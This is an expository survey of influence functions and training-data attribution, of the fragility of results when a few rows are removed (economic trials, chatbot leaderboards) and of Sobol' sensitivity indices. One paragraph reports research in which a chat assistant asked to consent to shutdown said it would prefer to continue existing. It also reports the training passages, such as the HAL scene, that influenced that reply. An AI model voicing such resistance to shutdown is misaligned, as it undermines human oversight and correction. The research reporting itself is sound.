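The correction matters most for the examples an analyst is usually looking for. When Rubinstein and Hopkins added a photograph of a car labeled "truck" to the training set, the plain formula understated how far that example moved the model. Because leverage differs between examples, the correction can change their ranking as well as their scores.

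### Koh and Liang's tests

The obstacle in 2017 was the size of the Hessian, which has 61 million entries for a model with 7,840 parameters and a trillion for a model with a million parameters. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes about as much computation as a gradient and doesn't require writing out the matrix. Koh and Liang therefore find $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ by repeated multiplication, using a matrix version of the series $1/h=1+(1-h)+(1-h)^2+\dots$. They do this once for each test example and then combine the result with the gradient of every training example.

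Their first check used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They fitted a logistic regression to 55,000 images and picked a test image that it misclassified. For each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, they refitted the model without that image. The estimated changes in the loss on the test image closely matched the actual changes.

Koh and Liang tested the formula on a convolutional network, which scans images with learned filters. The network was small, with 2,616 parameters, but it broke the formula's assumptions because its training had not converged after 500,000 steps and its loss did not curve upward in every direction. To compensate, they added 0.01 to the diagonal of the Hessian, which is known as damping. The correlation between estimated and actual changes was still 0.86 for the 100 most influential images. However, they measured the actual changes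 by continuing training from the existing parameters instead of starting again.

One of their applications shows how scores for training examples can reveal a problem that is hard to see in scores for variables. They fitted a logistic regression to 20,000 hospital records of diabetic patients, with 127 features, to predict readmission. The data included 24 children under ten. They deleted 20 who had not been readmitted, leaving four, three of whom had been. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficient for being a child did not stand out, because 14 other features had larger ones. But when they computed each training patient's influence on the prediction for one misclassified child, the four remaining children scored 30 to 40 times as high as the next most influential patient.

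Koh and Liang also perturbed the training images. Differentiating the influence formula with respect to an image's pixels shows which small changes would most worsen the prediction for a chosen test image. They retrained the top layer of a large image network on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. For 335 of the 591 test images that the network had classified correctly, an imperceptible change to one training photograph flipped the prediction. Changing ten photographs flipped it for all but one of the 591. So predictions, as well as their explanations, can change when a few training examples are altered slightly.

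### Deeper networks and a noisy yardstick

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how far these results extended, and their findings were mostly discouraging. They began with an iris flower classifier small enough for them to invert the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and actual influence was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network's layers from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

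On MNIST, the rank correlation for the worst-predicted test image fell from 0.87 with a small network like Koh and Liang's to 0.22 with ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. Even with the small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image, and it was much lower for moderately influential training images than for the most influential ones. Depth and weight decay do not explain all of the variation, since a 13-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, reached 0.63 with weight decay and 0.73 without.

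The worst result came from ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, where the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. Another experiment by Basu and colleagues casts doubt on how they measured the effect of deleting an image, which was to train for two more passes through the data without it. When they ran two more passes with nothing deleted, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Deleting one photograph in 1.2 million could hardly have had an effect large enough to detect among changes of that size. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the earlier experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* and concluded that the validation procedure may cause the apparent fragility.

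### What the formula computes when training stops early

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Three of them come from comparing the estimate with the wrong thing:

- Starting point: a neural network's loss has many minima, and retraining from scratch can end in a different one, while the formula describes a small movement from the current parameters.
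- Damping: adding a constant $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal has the same effect as penalising distance from the current parameters, which ordinary retraining does not do.
- Unfinished training: further training improves the fit to all the other examples too, which has nothing to do with the deleted one.

The remaining two parts are approximation errors, one from extrapolating along a straight line and the other from inverting the Hessian inexactly. For most of the networks tested, both were at least ten times smaller than the other three parts.

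Bae and colleagues then wrote down the problem that the formula does approximately solve. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped and $f(\theta,x_i)$ the model's prediction for example $i$. The solution, which they call the proximal Bregman response function, is

$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)-\varepsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

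$D_i$ measures how far a prediction has moved from its old value, and for squared-error loss it is proportional to the squared difference. The minimization therefore makes the model fit $z$ worse while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible. It makes sense for a half-trained network because $\theta^s$ is the exact minimum when $\varepsilon=0$. An approximate solution replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats predictions as linear in the parameters and so never has negative curvature.

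The table gives their rank correlations between influence estimates and three versions of the "true" change in test loss on MNIST.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Trained further from current parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
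| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

They deleted only 20 random examples for each network. Two unrelated lists of 20 numbers have a rank correlation beyond ±0.23 about a third of the time, so most of the figures for retraining are hard to tell from zero, but those in the last column are clearly different from zero.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response, rather than the effect of retraining without an example. Their calculations support this, but they defined the response using the influence formula's own assumptions. Close agreement therefore shows that the calculation works as intended, not that the response is useful. The response is probably good enough for finding mislabelled examples, since that task needs only a good ranking, but it is a poor prediction of what a company would get if it deleted a document and retrained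 the model.

### Language models with billions of parameters

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. Even repeated multiplication by the Hessian was too slow at that size, so they used an approximation called K-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers and assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. K-FAC can then represent each layer's curvature with two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block of the Hessian would have a trillion entries, while the two K-FAC matrices have a million each. The version they used, EK-FAC, also re-estimates the curvature along each of the directions defined by these matrices. It matched the older iterative method in accuracy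 and was far faster.

In one of their queries, a chat assistant was asked to consent to being shut down and replied that it would prefer to continue existing. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top training passages only shared fragments such as "continue existing" with the reply, and one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay. Another described a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues saw this shift from shared words to shared themes across many queries.

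Influence was also spread over many passages rather than concentrated in a few, which is evidence against simple memorisation. It depended heavily on word order. Passages had influence when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion, but their influence fell to nearly zero when the experimenters reversed the order.

Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response rather than against retraining, so these findings depend on that response. They say they do not address how well it captures the training phenomena of interest. They also searched only a fraction of the training text, used only some of each model's layers, and computed influences on the pretrained models even though the assistant's reply came from a fine-tuned one. These limits apply to the small and large models alike, so the comparison between model sizes is still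 informative.

### Random seeds and error bounds

Training the same network twice on the same data gives two different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines an example's influence as how removing it changes the whole distribution of models over training runs. The change can be measured in the mean of a prediction, its variance, or an overall distance between the distributions with and without the example. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another barely shifted the average but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. An analysis of averages would have missed the second effect.

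On this view, leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". If the standard deviation of a test loss across random seeds were 100 times the effect of deleting one example, it would take about 80,000 independent runs with the example, and as many without it, for the effect to be twice its standard error. Bae and colleagues reported near-zero correlations with retraining from scratch, which may then reflect noise in the retraining as well as a fault in the formula.

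Mlodozeniec and colleagues also offer a better justification for using the formula on neural networks. Unrolled differentiation, which takes a lot of computation, follows the effect of slightly lowering one example's weight through every step of training. The researchers prove that if training settles into a local minimum, and certain conditions on the loss and the step sizes hold, the derivative this method computes converges to the influence formula, apart from movements along directions in which the loss is flat. The minimum need not be unique. On a data set of concrete strengths, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 90 per cent late in training. An analyst could then train several models and shift each by its own estimate to approximate a sample of the models that training without the example would produce.

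For simpler models there are now sharp error bounds. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, compare the influence function with a single Newton step, which recomputes the Hessian without the removed examples. The Newton step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, as it is for the mean and for least squares. For logistic regression with $d$ normally distributed features and $n$ examples, where $d$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$, they find that removing one random example gives typical errors of

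$$\text{Newton step: } \frac{d}{n^2}\qquad\qquad \text{influence function: }\frac{d^{3/2}}{n^2}$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 features, the influence function's error is therefore roughly ten times as large. Removing one example moves the parameters by about $\sqrt d/n$ in this setting, so the influence function's relative error is about $d/n$. That is the average leverage, the same quantity that accounted for the shortfall in the five-number mean. Earlier guarantees required strong curvature over the whole range of possible parameters, and the new ones need it only near the Newton step. The proofs for logistic regression do not carry over to deep networks, where the loss has many minima.

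### Controlled retraining in 2026

Studies of large language models had mostly judged influence scores by reading the top passages and deciding whether they looked relevant. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, devised a stricter test. They trained models of the GPT-2 type on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), in four steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and separate the training sentences that contain it from the rest.
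2. Train one model on everything and another on the rest alone.
3. Keep the test items that the full model gets right and the other gets wrong, since the removed sentences evidently taught the full model those items.
4. Rank the training sentences by influence on each item, and count how many of the top ten contain the property.

The rankings came from a sample of about five million sentences. Each test item paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The main ranking ordered training sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct sentence and their influence on the incorrect one.

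Removing the relevant sentences often had a large effect. For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, accuracy at 5.6 billion tokens fell from 86 to 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Facts were harder to isolate. Filtering out the sentences that supported a fact lowered accuracy by only about three points, and just 261 facts from Wikipedia passed the third step.

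On average, sentences with the property scored higher than sentences without it, but the ten highest-scoring sentences often lacked it. The property appeared in up to 86 per cent of the top ten for constructions such as "There are few cars", at most 51 per cent for words such as "anymore" and for certain restrictions on questions, and 30 per cent for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, the figure reached 35 per cent with one training corpus and 26 per cent with Wikipedia. A simple keyword search found sentences with reflexive pronouns every time.

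Sindlinger and colleagues compared K-FAC with two other treatments of the Hessian. GradSim leaves it out and compares only gradients, while TrackStar estimates the curvature from how the gradients vary together. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar did best on facts. GradSim was consistently the weakest, so even a rough estimate of the curvature is worthwhile.

Many of the sentences that lacked the property were still related to it. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts from Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19 per cent mentioned both. The experimenters scaled every gradient to the same length, so fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." could rank highly because of one name. They also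 trained each model with only one seed, so nobody knows how much these percentages would change in a second run.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether high scores are warranted for sentences that lack the property. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they selected the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus. They then retrained without those sentences, keeping the same starting parameters and data order. For every phenomenon and in all five models, accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points. In the five phenomena with enough examples for a comparison, accuracy also fell further than when they removed 60,000 sentences that did contain the phenomenon.

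This changes how to read the low percentages that Sindlinger and colleagues report. Counting sentences with the property tests whether influence scores match a linguist's idea of the evidence, but a sentence without the property can still have helped teach the model. However, the result of Dai and colleagues concerns large groups of sentences and small models of about 67 million parameters, so it is little evidence that the top ten sentences are in the right order.

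### Choosing what to compare the scores with

Leave-one-out retraining became the standard check because it is easy to define, but it suits some purposes better than others. An investigator who wants to know why a deployed model gave a particular answer doesn't need to consider the models that other seeds would have produced. The local response of the existing model is arguably a better target for that investigator, as long as nobody presents it as a forecast of retraining. A publisher seeking payment for a document, or a company deciding whether to delete it, needs a forecast of retraining, averaged over seeds.

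Even a perfect leave-one-out forecast can mislead when the training data contain repetition. If forty articles state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, deleting any one of them may change nothing, although deleting all forty might remove the fact from the model. Each article then has an effect near zero, and its author would earn nothing if payment depended on that effect. This is probably the normal case for text that people copy and paraphrase millions of times, and removing the whole group is the more useful perturbation.

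## Removing under one per cent of the data: economic trials and chatbot rankings

Deleting forty articles about Warsaw is easy to plan because they obviously belong together, but in most data sets nobody knows in advance which rows act as a group. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021) search for the small fraction of rows, such as 1 per cent, whose removal would do most to change a study's finding, and ask whether removing them could overturn it.

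Most of their examples are regressions in which one coefficient measures the effect of a policy. The conclusion is either the coefficient's sign or whether the coefficient is statistically significant, meaning more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The maximum influence perturbation is the largest change in the quantity of interest that removing at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the rows can cause. Finding it exactly means refitting the model once for each subset that could be removed. There are about a billion ways to remove four rows from 400, so at one second per refit, trying them all would take more than 33 years.

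### Sorting the rows by influence

Give row $n$ a weight $w_n$, which is 1 if the analyst keeps the row and 0 if not, and let $\phi(w)$ be the quantity of interest. The influence score of row $n$ is the derivative $\psi_n=\partial\phi/\partial w_n$, taken with all the weights at 1. It comes from the same formula that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks. For a set $S$ of removed rows,

$$\phi(\text{without }S)\;\approx\;\phi(\text{all rows})-\sum_{n\in S}\psi_n$$

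Because this approximation simply adds up the effects of single rows, the most damaging set consists of the rows with the largest scores. To lower a positive coefficient below zero, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Fit the model once to all $N$ rows and compute every $\psi_n$.
2. Sort the scores and select the largest, up to $\alpha N$ of them.
3. Add them up to get the approximate maximum influence perturbation, and compare the sum with the coefficient.
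4. Remove the selected rows and refit the model to see whether the sign really changes.

The test for significance, rather than sign, uses the lower end of the confidence interval as $\phi$. If removing data pushes the upper end below zero, the result becomes significant with the opposite sign.

If refitting the model without the selected rows changes the sign, the reversal is certain, and anyone can confirm it by deleting the same rows. An unchanged sign is inconclusive, because some other small set of rows might still reverse it.

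### Medicaid, cash transfers and small loans

Broderick and colleagues applied the method to several well-known randomised trials. The Oregon trial used a 2008 lottery for places in Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Progresa gave cash to poor households in randomly chosen Mexican villages, and researchers also measured consumption among their non-poor neighbours. The microcredit trials, in seven countries, gave some communities or borrowers better access to small loans. The table shows some of the results, with approximate sample sizes.

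| Trial and outcome | Rows | Estimate (standard error) | Removed to flip the sign | Removed to change significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon: health not poor | 23,400 | 0.099 (0.018) | 155 | 100 |
| Oregon: days not limited by poor health | 21,900 | 1.32 (0.56) | 73 | 10 |
| Progresa: poor households, last period | 10,500 | 33.9 (4.5) | 697 | 435 |
| Progresa: non-poor households, last period | 4,300 | 21.5 (9.4) | 30 | 3 |
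| Microcredit in Mexico: profit | 16,600 | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 | 14 |
| Microcredit in Mongolia: profit | 960 | −0.34 (0.22) | 16 | 2 |

Although the first Oregon estimate is 5.5 standard errors from zero, removing 0.66 per cent of the respondents reverses its sign, and removing 219 people, or 0.94 per cent, produces a significant effect in the opposite direction. The Progresa result for poor households is much more stable, since reversing it requires removing more than 6 per cent of the rows. Least squares can be this stable despite its breakdown point of $1/n$ because deleting rows does much less harm than replacing them with arbitrary values.

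In the Mexican microcredit trial, removing one household changed the sign of the estimated effect on profit. The original estimate was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, adjusted for purchasing power, and the household's influence score was 4.95. The formula therefore predicted an estimate of 0.40 without that household, and refitting the model gave 0.40. Removing 15 households raised the estimate to 7.03, with a standard error of 2.55, which is statistically significant.

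The same household also accounts for much of the trial's uncertainty. The squared standard error of an estimate is roughly the sum of the squared influence scores. Here that sum is $5.88^2=34.6$, and this household contributes $4.95^2=24.5$, or about 70 per cent. Without it the standard error should be about 3.2, and the refit gave 3.19. The ordinary standard error was enough to show that the estimate was very noisy, but not that a single household was largely responsible.

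Removing extreme values beforehand, or modelling them explicitly, does not necessarily make results stable. The Progresa researchers had dropped non-poor households with consumption above 10,000, but the results for the remaining non-poor households were still the fragile ones. Broderick and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to all seven microcredit trials together, with a component designed for extreme profits. One of its average effects lost significance when they removed 9 of roughly 35,000 households.

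### Why a larger sample does not help

Suppose a million observations follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is $1/\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=0.001$, so the mean is 20 standard errors above zero. The largest 10,000 observations, or 1 per cent, lie on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. Removing them leaves 99 per cent of the data and lowers the mean by $(0.01\times2.67)/0.99$, or about 0.027, which takes it from 0.02 to −0.007. A naive test on the remaining rows would put this new mean about 7 standard errors below zero.

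More data would make no difference, because the largest 1 per cent of a normal sample lies just as far out in a billion observations as in a million, and makes up the same share of the total. The standard error, by contrast, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. The table compares the two thresholds for normal data with a standard deviation of 1.

| Sample size | Smallest significant mean | Smallest mean that survives losing the top 1% | The same, in standard errors |
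|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.027 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.0062 | 0.027 | 8.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0020 | 0.027 | 27 |

With 1,000 observations, every significant mean survives the removal. Above roughly 5,000, some significant means are fragile, and the range of these fragile means widens as the sample grows.

Broderick and colleagues extend this argument to regression and many other methods by splitting the approximate maximum change into two factors. The noise, $\hat\sigma_\psi$, is the standard error multiplied by $\sqrt N$, and it settles to a constant in large samples. The shape, $\hat{\mathcal T}_\alpha$, depends on how the influence scores are distributed. If $\Delta$ is the change needed to overturn the conclusion, the method finds the analysis fragile when

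$$\frac{\Delta}{\hat\sigma_\psi}\le\hat{\mathcal T}_\alpha$$

whereas an estimate fails the usual significance test when $\Delta/\hat\sigma_\psi\le1.96/\sqrt N$. Only the second threshold contains $N$.

For $\alpha=0.01$, the shape is 0.0266 with normal influence scores and cannot exceed 0.0995, which it reaches when all the removed rows have equal influence. Heavy tails lower the shape, to 0.0022 for a Cauchy distribution. Outliers still make an analysis more fragile because they increase the noise. An analysis can also be fragile when its model is correct. Broderick and colleagues simulated 5,000-row regressions that satisfied every assumption, and some were fragile because the effect was small compared with the noise.

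A finding of no significant effect is even more vulnerable in large samples. A shift of less than four standard errors is enough to make such an estimate significant in either direction. That distance shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, but the shift that removing 1 per cent of the data can produce does not. In the Indian microcredit trial, which had about 6,800 households, removing one household made an insignificant estimate significant.

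### Sets that the approximation misses

The sorting method can miss a small set of points whose removal reverses a result. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) constructed simple examples in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*. In one, 1,000 points scatter around a line with slope −1, and a single outlier sits a million units away along both axes. The outlier pulls the fitted slope to almost +1, so removing it reverses the sign. But because the fitted line passes almost exactly through the outlier, its residual is nearly zero, and so is its influence score. The method selects an ordinary point instead. The exact deletion formula identifies the outlier because it corrects for the outlier's very high leverage.

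That correction does not prevent masking. In a second example, ten points lie far from the other 1,000 and change the slope from −0.99 to 0.52. If any one of the ten is removed, the other nine keep the fitted line in place, so adding up the effects of single deletions underestimates their joint effect, even when each is calculated exactly. Huang and colleagues found the same failure in data on gene activity in 65,539 mouse brain cells. Removing 172 cells, or 0.26 per cent, reversed the association between two genes, but the sorting method found no reversal even when allowed to remove 1 per cent.

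A greedy search found the responsible rows in all these cases. It removes the most influential row, refits the model, recomputes every score and repeats. On simulated data with 75,000 rows and 50 variables, it took 75 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for sorting. Researchers can construct data on which the greedy search also fails, but Huang and colleagues found no realistic example for the version that uses exact deletion effects. They recommend plotting the data, since a scatter plot would have shown the distant points immediately.

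The approximation can also be wrong when a model restricts the values a parameter can take. In their Bayesian analysis, Broderick and colleagues looked for 177 households whose removal would make the effect of microcredit more uniform across countries. They measured the variation by the logarithm of a standard deviation. The approximation predicted a fall from −3.10 to −4.97, but refitting the model without those households gave −1.60, an increase. A standard deviation cannot go below zero, and a straight-line extrapolation is unreliable near that limit.

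### Proving that no small set exists

To show that a result is robust, an analyst has to rule out every small set of rows whose removal could overturn it, including those that no search has found. In *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) gave algorithms with guarantees for regressions with few variables, allowing rows to be removed fractionally. For some regressions on Boston house prices, they certified that the sign would survive the loss of more than half the data. In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Freund and Hopkins (2023) used exact optimisation and found that ruling out small sets was still a serious computational problem with three or more variables.

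In *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) produced useful guarantees for much larger regressions. Their first algorithm, ACRE, splits the effect of a removal into the sum of the influence scores and a remainder, and bounds the remainder. Its bounds are poor when the data contain categories such as country or year, because removing every row in a small category leaves its coefficient undefined. A second algorithm, OHARE, handles categories separately. The table compares the smallest sets of removals that earlier methods had found with the minimum size that OHARE certifies. The regressions differ slightly from those of Broderick and colleagues, so the counts also differ.

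| Regression | Rows | Removal known to flip the sign | Certified minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progresa: non-poor households, first period | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Progresa: non-poor households, last period | 4,191 | 26 | 20 |
| Progresa: poor households, last period | 10,368 | 555 | 178 |
| Oregon: health not poor | 23,361 | 149 | 40 |
| Oregon: days not limited by poor health | 21,881 | 72 | 21 |
| Nightlights | 3,895 | 110 | 29 |

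The two numbers in the first row are equal, so the minimum is exactly five households. The Nightlights regression comes from a 2022 study of whether democracies publish more accurate growth figures than dictatorships, and it has 209 variables, most of them indicators for categories. The true minimum for the Oregon results could be less than a third of the known figure, so they may be more fragile than Broderick and colleagues reported. These guarantees cover linear regression and some analyses built from it, but there are no comparable guarantees yet for neural networks.

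### Which chatbot comes first?

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users put a question to two language models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each language model $i$ gets a score $\theta_i$, and the probability that it beats model $j$ is

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

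Two chatbots with equal scores each have a 50 per cent probability of winning, and a lead of 1 raises the higher scorer's probability to 73 per cent. The fitted scores are those that make the recorded votes most probable. To include ties, Chatbot Arena counts each win or loss twice and each tie as one win and one loss.

Some votes affect a ranking much more than others. Suppose A and B never meet, but each plays 100 matches against C, whose score is fixed at zero. A wins 90 and B wins 91. The fitted scores are $\ln(90/10)=2.20$ for A and $\ln(91/9)=2.31$ for B, so B ranks first. Removing two of A's losses raises its score to $\ln(90/8)=2.42$ and puts it ahead. Putting A ahead by removing only B's wins would require removing eleven. A's fitted probability of beating C is 0.9, so a loss lowers A's score much more than a win raises it.

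*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the method of Broderick and colleagues to chatbot rankings. A rank changes in jumps, so it has no useful derivative, but the difference between two models' scores has one. The set of the top $k$ models changes exactly when some model inside it falls below some model outside it. With $M$ models, that leaves at most $k(M-k)$ pairs to check. For each pair, the algorithm sorts all the votes by their influence on the score difference, removes those that most favour the current order, and refits the scores. It starts with the closest pair and stops at the first reversal. Checking pairs in this way would also work for a list of a model's five most important variables, as long as each importance score changes smoothly with the weights on the data.

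The Chatbot Arena votes came from arena-human-preference-55k, a historical public release of 57,477 votes, not from the live leaderboard. Its top two models were GPT-4-1106-preview and GPT-4-0125-preview, both long since superseded. Removing two votes, or 0.003 per cent, swapped their ranks. The paper is inconsistent about which originally ranked first, but the 0125 version lost both of the removed votes, so deleting them must have raised it to first place.

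Both of GPT-4's defeats were surprising. One user had asked how to make Python classes that others could install, and preferred an answer from the much weaker Vicuna-13b that broke off before the end. The other had asked for C++ projects to put on a CV, and preferred a list from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, though many of its ideas had no particular connection to C++. Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, which chose GPT-4's both times.

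The table shows how many results it was enough to remove to change first place in each ranking tested. The method can miss smaller sets, so the true minimum may be lower.

| Ranking | Judge | Results removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
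| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Users | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web programming) | Users | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | Users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | Match results | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench uses 80 carefully designed questions and, in its human version, expert judges, most of them graduate students. Huang and colleagues think this probably explains why its ranking is more robust than Chatbot Arena's. But MT-bench also compares only six models, and the gaps between them may be wider. The NBA ranking is almost as fragile as Chatbot Arena's, even though basketball results involve no careless voters, which suggests that close competition at the top is enough to make a ranking fragile. The researchers tested this by deleting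 every Chatbot Arena match that involved the second-placed model. Changing the leader then required removing 38 votes instead of two.

The outcome was very different when Huang and colleagues removed 1 per cent of the results at random, 100 times for each ranking. The top model kept first place in 77 of the 100 trials on Chatbot Arena and in every trial on the other rankings. The 23 trials in which it lost first place suggest that the top two models were close to a tie, which a list of ranks does not show.

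Chatbot Arena also publishes a more cautious ranking, which places one model above another only if their bootstrap confidence intervals do not overlap. Several models can therefore share first place. Removing just 29 votes, or 0.05 per cent, still changed which models were in that leading group. Treating close models as tied makes the ranking more stable, but the tied group still has a cut-off, and a few votes can move a model across it.

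### Is the worst case a fair test?

Anyone who can choose deletions after seeing the results can undo many true findings. The example with a million observations contains no errors, and its result reverses only because the upper tail is cut off. Every sample has a most influential 1 per cent, so some of the change from removing it is due to random sampling. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, object that researchers had no formal way to tell this expected influence from excessive influence.

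They supply a test for linear regression, based on the distribution of the maximum influence under random sampling. For sets of a fixed size in heavy-tailed data, this is a Fréchet distribution, in which very large values are fairly common. For light-tailed data, or for sets that grow with the sample, it is a Gumbel distribution, in which very large values are rare. A household that determines the sign of a result may therefore be unremarkable in heavy-tailed data such as profits but suspicious in light-tailed data such as heights.

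Broderick and colleagues agree that a fragile result can be valid by the usual standards, and they do not want researchers to discard it. They propose reporting fragility next to the standard error, which measures only how an estimate would vary across random samples from one population. People drop out of real samples for non-random reasons, and governments apply the findings to other people in later years. They argue that if removing a few rows reverses a result, readers should be less confident that it will hold for a slightly different population.

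The point about missing people is the stronger of the two. The Oregon analysis includes only people who answered a survey, and if sick lottery winners were less likely to answer than sick losers, the missing rows could resemble a worst-case set. Fragility is a reason to doubt that a result holds in other populations only to the extent that the true effect differs between households. If microcredit raised every household's profit by the same amount, changing the mix of households would not alter the true effect, but an analyst could still reverse the estimate by deleting the luckiest households with access to loans and the unluckiest without.

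How much the warning matters also depends on what the average is for. Broderick and colleagues compare microcredit with the agricultural trials for which statisticians developed many of their methods. A farmer who wants a large total harvest does not care if one plant produces most of it. But if microcredit raised average profit by making one household rich and leaving the rest destitute, a government could reasonably call the programme a failure.

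## The Ishigami function: why a derivative at one point can miss an important input

Removing rows tests how much an explanation depends on the training data. An analyst with a finished model can instead change its inputs and see how the output responds. Engineers often try out methods for doing this on a formula that T. Ishigami and T. Homma published in 1990:

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\sin x_1+7\sin^2x_2+0.1\,x_3^4\sin x_1$$

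The three inputs are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between −π and π. The model doesn't have to be fitted to data, and its importance scores have exact values. OpenTURNS's *The Ishigami function* lists many of them. If two exact scores rank the inputs differently, they must measure different things.

A local analysis uses the function's three partial derivatives, which are $(1+0.1x_3^4)\cos x_1$, $7\sin 2x_2$ and $0.4x_3^3\sin x_1$. At the origin they equal 1, 0 and 0, so $x_1$ appears to be the only input that matters. At $x_1=\pi/2$, $x_2=\pi/4$ and $x_3=2$ they equal 0, 7 and 3.2, so $x_1$ appears to have no effect while the other two inputs do. The derivatives are correct at each point, but neither set describes the function over its whole range.

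### Dividing the variance

Variance-based sensitivity analysis asks how much of the output's variance comes from each input. Let $Y$ be the output and $V$ its variance. To isolate one input, average the output over all the others and see how much that average varies, which gives $V_i=\mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid x_i])$. For the Ishigami function:

- $x_1$: the average of $x_3^4$ is $\pi^4/5$, or 19.5, and the average of $7\sin^2x_2$ is 3.5. The average output for a given $x_1$ is therefore $3.5+2.95\sin x_1$. The variance of $\sin x_1$ is ½, so $V_1=2.95^2/2=4.35$.
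- $x_2$: both terms containing $\sin x_1$ average to zero, which leaves $7\sin^2x_2$. Its variance is 49/8, or 6.125.
- $x_3$: the average output is 3.5 whatever the value of $x_3$, so $V_3=0$.

Subtracting the mean and these single-input parts from the function leaves $0.1\,(x_3^4-\pi^4/5)\sin x_1$, an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_3$ with a variance of 3.37. Because the inputs are independent, the parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the total, 13.845.

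The Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', express these amounts as shares. An input's first-order index is the share it accounts for alone, and its total index also includes every interaction it takes part in:

$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid x_i])}{V}\qquad\qquad T_i=\frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x_{-i})]}{V}$$

Here $x_{-i}$ means all the inputs except $x_i$, so $T_i$ is the average share of variance that would remain if an analyst knew $x_{-i}$.

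| Input | Derivative at the origin | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.76, and the remaining 0.24 is due to the interaction. The total indices add up to 1.24 because they count the interaction twice, once for $x_1$ and once for $x_3$.

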